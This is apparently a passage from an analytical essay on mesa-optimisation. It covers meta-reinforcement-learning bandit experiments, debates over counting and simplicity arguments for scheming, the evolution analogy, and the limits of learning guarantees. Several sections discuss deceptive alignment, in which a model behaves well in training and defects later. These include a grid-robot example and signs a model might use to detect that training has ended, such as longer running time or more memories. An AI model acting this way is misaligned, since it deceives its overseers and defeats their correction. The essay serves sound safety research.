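Hubinger and colleagues thought that, of existing research, two reinforcement learning papers had come closest to producing mesa-optimisers. *RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) and *Learning to reinforcement learn* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2016) adapted Hochreiter and colleagues' 2001 method to use rewards instead of correct answers. Both teams trained recurrent networks on many related problems, such as bandits with different payoffs. At each step the network received its last action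 and the reward that followed. It kept its memory throughout each problem, and the researchers cleared it before the next one.

The outer algorithm adjusted the weights to increase total reward over all the attempts at a problem, so a network could do better by using its first attempts to find out which arm (option) gave the most reward. Duan and colleagues tested the trained networks on 1,000 new bandits for each setting and compared them with human-designed methods, including the Gittins index, which is optimal for a closely related version of the problem, and UCB1, a standard method with proven guarantees.

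| Total reward | Random choice | Gittins index | UCB1 | Trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 arms, 100 pulls | 49.9 | 82.8 | 82.4 | 83.5 |
| 50 arms, 500 pulls | 249.6 | 463.7 | 457.6 | 438.9 |

Wang and colleagues trained an LSTM on 20,000 two-armed bandits and then tested it on new ones with its weights frozen. It did better than two standard methods, UCB and Thompson sampling, but not as well as the Gittins index. When they removed the reward from the network's input, its performance fell to chance, so the learning depended on the rewards in its context.

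The learned procedure can differ greatly from the one that trained the weights. For instance, it may explore differently or change its beliefs much faster. *Causal Reasoning from Meta-reinforcement Learning* (2019) makes the same point and uses the method to look for agents that learn about causes. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, notes that one can separate the inner and outer stages in theory, although there is only one network. Lin and colleagues' 2026 method for language models, which rewards success across three attempts at the same game, still uses the same basic design.

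It is hard to tell what such an agent aims for. Reward is used to train the weights and is also an input to the network. The network might use this input only as evidence about which arm is better, or it might aim to make the input large. In an ordinary bandit, both lead to the same pulls, just as doors and red things were equivalent in the mazes.

### The 2020 dispute

In 2020, Adam Scholl's post *Matt Botvinick on the spontaneous emergence of learning*, on the safety researchers' discussion site the Alignment Forum, drew attention to DeepMind's later work on such agents. Some readers took the results as evidence that inner optimisers arise by default. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, was willing to say that the agent had learned a learning algorithm, but he replied that the results followed from basic theory and should barely change anyone's beliefs. He reasoned that the best policy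 for an unfamiliar bandit has to use past rewards, and that reinforcement learning often finds a policy close to the best one.

A small example supports him. Wang and colleagues also used bandits in which one arm pays 90% of the time and the other 10%. An agent can handle these by keeping a single number that starts at zero. It adds 1 when the first arm pays or the second fails, and subtracts 1 when the first fails or the second pays. It pulls the first arm if the number is positive, the second if it is negative, and a random one if it is zero. On its first pull, the agent earns 0.5 on average. On its second, it picks the better arm 90% of the time and earns 0.9 · 0.9 + 0.1 · 0.1 = 0.82 on average. This rule is optimal for these bandits. The agent improves with experience while its program stays fixed, but it doesn't search through anything.

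Networks with and without an inner search would both do well on bandits, so good results barely help to tell which kind a network is. Shah distinguished two meanings of mesa-optimisation. If it means that the weights encode a search algorithm, the bandit results are almost no evidence for it. If it means that a policy learns without gradient descent, any intelligent policy will do so, and observing it is not a discovery. Evan Hubinger, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, agreed that the results were not evidence about the internal structure of models.

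*Where Do Human Heuristics Come From?* (2019) had already described this kind of training both as learning a reinforcement-learning algorithm and as learning an ordinary policy for a world in which the network can't observe which task it currently faces.

One reply in the discussion was that agents in this line of work had also learned to find their way through new mazes, which is hard to imagine without something like search. Another was that the DeepMind researchers had tested whether the learned system planned ahead and concluded that it did. That experiment is better evidence than success on bandits, because the two hypotheses predict different results. But it is still behavioural evidence, and a network might produce the same results using well-chosen heuristics instead of planning.

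The second reply avoided the question of search. If a safety guarantee relies on a system lacking some capability, any ability to learn while running may break the guarantee. Shah's objection doesn't affect this point, because if learning within a run was predictable all along, a guarantee that ignores it was never sound.

*Why almost every RL agent does learned optimization* (2023), by the AI safety company Conjecture, argues that the conditions for this kind of learning are normal in reinforcement learning. An agent needs observations related to its rewards, observations related to its past actions, some form of memory and a range of tasks. Even a single maze provides a range of tasks if the agent starts from different places. Conjecture is more concerned about learned planning, which it expects to emerge in larger agents, than about learned reinforcement learning, which it does not consider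 dangerous in itself.

Its main reason is the Bayesian average described earlier, applied to actions instead of observations:

P(a | h) = ∫ P(a | ψ, h) · P(ψ | h) dψ

Here a is the best action, h is the history and ψ is the hidden task. The formula is weak evidence about how a network would choose its actions. A network could approximate it by considering a few likely tasks, working out the best action in each, and choosing the one that does best overall, which would look a lot like planning. But Conjecture concedes that heuristics might work too. The optimal coin predictor also computes an average, over infinitely many possible coins, and it needs only two counts and a division.

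### Counting goals

Some arguments try to predict a model's goals without identifying any mechanism inside it. They usually concern deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training to pursue a different objective later. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a robot that runs through a small grid five times. The developers want it to reach corner A, but its own objective is to reach corner B as often as possible. They correct any mistake it makes in the first two runs and then leave it unchanged. If the robot goes to B on the first run, they retrain it and it reaches B only once, whereas if it goes to A twice before switching to B, it reaches B three times.

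This strategy requires an objective that extends beyond the next weight update, some knowledge of what training rewards, and an expectation that the corrections will stop. The in-context objective in small transformers doesn't meet the first condition because it covers only the current sequence.

Joe Carlsmith's 2023 report *Scheming AIs* examines an argument that a model might nevertheless end up with this strategy. According to the argument, only a fairly narrow set of goals would make a model behave well in training for its own sake, but a huge variety of long-term goals would give it a strategic reason to do so. If training selects from all the goals that score well, most of the candidates would make the model a schemer. Carlsmith prefers a looser version, in which scheming should be taken seriously unless there is some reason to think that training avoids it. Hubinger and colleagues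 similarly say that most objectives that match the base objective on the training data will differ from it elsewhere.

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope replied that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't generalise. A function from ten binary digits to one has 1,024 possible inputs. If the training data include 1,000 of them, about 16.8 million functions fit the data perfectly, but fewer than one in a thousand of these get at least 20 of the other 24 inputs right. Yet networks trained on simple rules routinely predict unseen cases well, because training doesn't choose evenly among the functions that fit.

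Whether training is more likely to produce a scheming goal or an honest one depends on the total probability of each group, not the number of goals in it. If training gives each of 1,000 scheming goals a probability of one in a million, their total probability is 0.001, a tenth that of a single honest goal with a probability of 0.01. If each scheming goal instead has a probability of one in ten thousand, their total is 0.1, ten times that of the honest goal. Belrose and Pope's objection therefore shows that we can learn little from counting goals without measuring the inductive bias, but not that scheming is unlikely. They also doubt that a network has a separate part for its goal that training could fill in many ways.

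### Simplicity, and whose bias counts

The obvious candidate for such a bias is a preference for simpler models. Under a common formal version, a model whose description takes K bits has a prior probability proportional to 2<sup>−K</sup>, so a model with a description 10 bits shorter is about 1,000 times as likely. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that a deceptive model might be simpler than one that has adopted the full base objective as its own. It can store less about what training rewards because it can work out the details from its environment during each run.

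This argument depends on learning from context, but it favours deception less clearly than it may seem to, because a model could also aim to do whatever the base objective turns out to be and learn the details in the same way. Hubinger and colleagues call this corrigible alignment and accept that it has the same advantage in simplicity. They think deception is still more likely, because a model has to understand the base objective before it can adopt this aim, and by then it may already be deceptive. That claim is about the order in which abilities develop, which simplicity does not determine. They add that a deceptive model has to take time to look for chances to defect, so any pressure for fast computation makes deception less likely.

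A measure of simplicity also depends on the language used to write the descriptions. For a network with random weights, the architecture more or less provides that language. A network already trained on a lot of text can presumably represent some goals with very small changes, because it already has the concepts. If so, the bias that matters in later training depends partly on the earlier data.

In Baines and colleagues' shipping experiment, the same fine-tuning gave two copies of a model opposite preferences because they had previously been trained on different documents. Someone who ranked the two motives by their simplicity for the architecture would have predicted the same result for both copies.

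A defender of simplicity arguments can reply that the earlier documents were also training data, so the outer learner's bias and all its training data together determine how likely each final set of weights is. This is correct, but it makes the argument much harder to use. The defender now needs to know the bias of the entire training run, including how each stage changes what the model learns from the next, and nobody has measured that for a large model.

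Even a perfect prediction of a model's weights would leave out what the model learns from its context. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro showed misaligned behavior after being given examples of bad advice. What a model infers from an ambiguous prompt depends on the inner learner's bias. A developer could measure that bias by giving the model prompts that fit two aims equally well and checking which aim it follows when the two conflict.

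### The comparison with evolution

Natural selection is often the main example of an outer process whose product has goals of its own. It favours organisms that pass on more of their genes, but people care about many other things, and some choose not to have children. Hubinger and colleagues warn that the example would not hold up under close scrutiny, but they present it as an illustration and, to some extent, a proof that such a mismatch can happen.

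Nate Soares relies more on the comparison in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022). He expects AI systems to reach a point at which their abilities suddenly apply far beyond their training, while their alignment does not. His precedent is humans, whose intelligence turned out to be useful for things no ancestor had done, such as space travel, but did not make them care more about spreading their genes.

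In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), Quintin Pope objects that this comparison matches the wrong processes. Evolution shaped a brain that learns and a set of built-in rewards, rather than training people's behaviour directly, and people learn most of what they know during their lives. For most of humanity's past, nearly all of this learning was lost when a person died. Human abilities grew quickly once culture let each generation build on the last. Developers adjust a model's weights directly and keep the results, so Pope sees no similar loss of learning that, once fixed, would produce a sudden jump in ability.

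The disagreement turns on which process in AI corresponds to evolution.

| In humans | If evolution is like training | If evolution is like designing the learner |
|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Training the weights | People choosing architectures and training methods |
| Learning during a lifetime | Learning from context | Training the weights |
| Culture | Memory files and shared documents | Data and weights passed on to later models |

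In-context learning gives the middle column some support, since a trained language model contains a second learner that its developers did not write. But the proportions are very different from the human case. A context of a million tokens is 1/550,000 of the text that the *Deep Ignorance* models trained on. Hubinger and colleagues also note that evolution can change a brain only through DNA, which specifies it indirectly, whereas gradient descent sets every weight directly. Training can therefore put detailed behaviour into a model, while evolution had to leave most of the details to learning.

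These differences could shrink. Agents with stored memory keep what they learn between sessions, some training methods now reward improvement over several attempts, and architectures such as Hope can store what a model reads in longer-lasting memory. The comparison between evolution and training will become more apt if deployed systems learn more of what they know after training. Pope's argument is strongest for models that do nearly all their learning during training.

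The human case may also have more than two levels. Conjecture cites evidence from 2018 that the prefrontal cortex, a brain region important for planning, works like the agents of Duan and colleagues. Slow changes to connections in the brain would train a faster learner that works through neural activity. If so, evolution built one learner, which trained another, and it is unclear which of these processes corresponds to gradient descent.

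Automated searches for learning algorithms test part of the comparison more directly. People have designed most learning algorithms, but Lehman (2025) describes work by Oh and colleagues in which an algorithm created a state-of-the-art reinforcement-learning method. An outer search can therefore produce a learner as good as the best that people have written. But the researchers were deliberately looking for a learning algorithm and could test the result as one. Hubinger and colleagues call this meta-optimisation and distinguish it from a search that appears inside a model because it helps with some other task.

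Evolution shows that an outer process can produce a learner with different aims, but it is only one case, so it doesn't show how often this happens or whether gradient descent would do the same.

### What a learning guarantee covers

A learning-theoretic guarantee is a proof that a specified learner's error stays below some limit under stated assumptions. If such a limit applied to everything a model does after deployment, developers would hardly need to predict its goals.

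A standard bound shows how much of the inner learner a guarantee can cover. Suppose a developer draws N training tasks independently from some distribution and chooses one of H possible networks. Each network's loss on a task is between 0 and 1 and measures how well it learns that task from its context. With a probability of at least 1 − δ,

average loss on new tasks ≤ average loss on training tasks + √[(ln H + ln(1/δ)) / (2N)]

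With a million tasks, 2<sup>1000</sup> possible networks and δ = 0.01, the last term is about 0.019. So a bound on the outer learner can also cover the inner learner on new tasks from the same distribution. Applying the bound doesn't require knowing how the inner learner works.

The same formula is useless for large models. For a model the size of GPT-3, with 16 bits per weight, the developer would need almost 100 trillion independent tasks to bring the last term down to 0.1. More refined bounds can do better, but a body of text does not come divided into independent tasks. The bound also covers only the average loss, so a model with an average loss of 0.02 could fail completely on a kind of task that makes up 1% of the total.

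New kinds of task are a bigger problem. The agent that keeps a single number is optimal when one arm gives a reward 90% of the time and the other 10%, but it can fail on a bandit whose arms give rewards 70% and 60% of the time. Whenever the worse arm gives a reward, the agent counts this as evidence against the better one, because only one arm could be good in its training. A short calculation shows that it eventually settles on the worse arm permanently about 32% of the time. UCB1 avoids this by adding a bonus to each arm's average that grows while the arm goes untried, so it keeps returning to every arm. Its guarantee holds for any reward probabilities, whereas the learned rule is good only for bandits like those it trained on.

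Wang and colleagues claim only that their method should perform well on average for problems from the training distribution or slight modifications of it. *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* (2023) points out that even on the training distribution, a learned algorithm approximates the Bayes-optimal one only if the network is expressive enough and training finds the global optimum. Duan and colleagues' hardest bandit problem, with 50 arms and 500 pulls, shows that the second condition can fail. Their network fell short of the Gittins index when they trained it with reinforcement learning, but the same architecture matched the index when they trained it to copy the index's choices, so the network could represent a better algorithm than the one reinforcement learning found.

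Defenders of guarantees can reply that developers could train on a broader distribution and restrict the model to tasks from it. This would help with ordinary errors, and Goddard and colleagues' experiments suggest that broad training can even carry over to tasks outside the training range. It would help less with a deceptive model, which would check for any sign that training had ended. Hubinger and colleagues list a longer running time and access to more memories as possible signs. An agent that learns over months of use will show both, so keeping its situation identical to training would make it much less useful.

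A bound on a model's loss also doesn't identify the model's goal. An agent that seeks doors and one that seeks red things satisfy the same bound as long as every door is red. Researchers have proofs about the inner learner only in very simple cases, such as Zheng and colleagues' one-layer linear transformer. Even there, a proof that training produces gradient descent doesn't guarantee good predictions.
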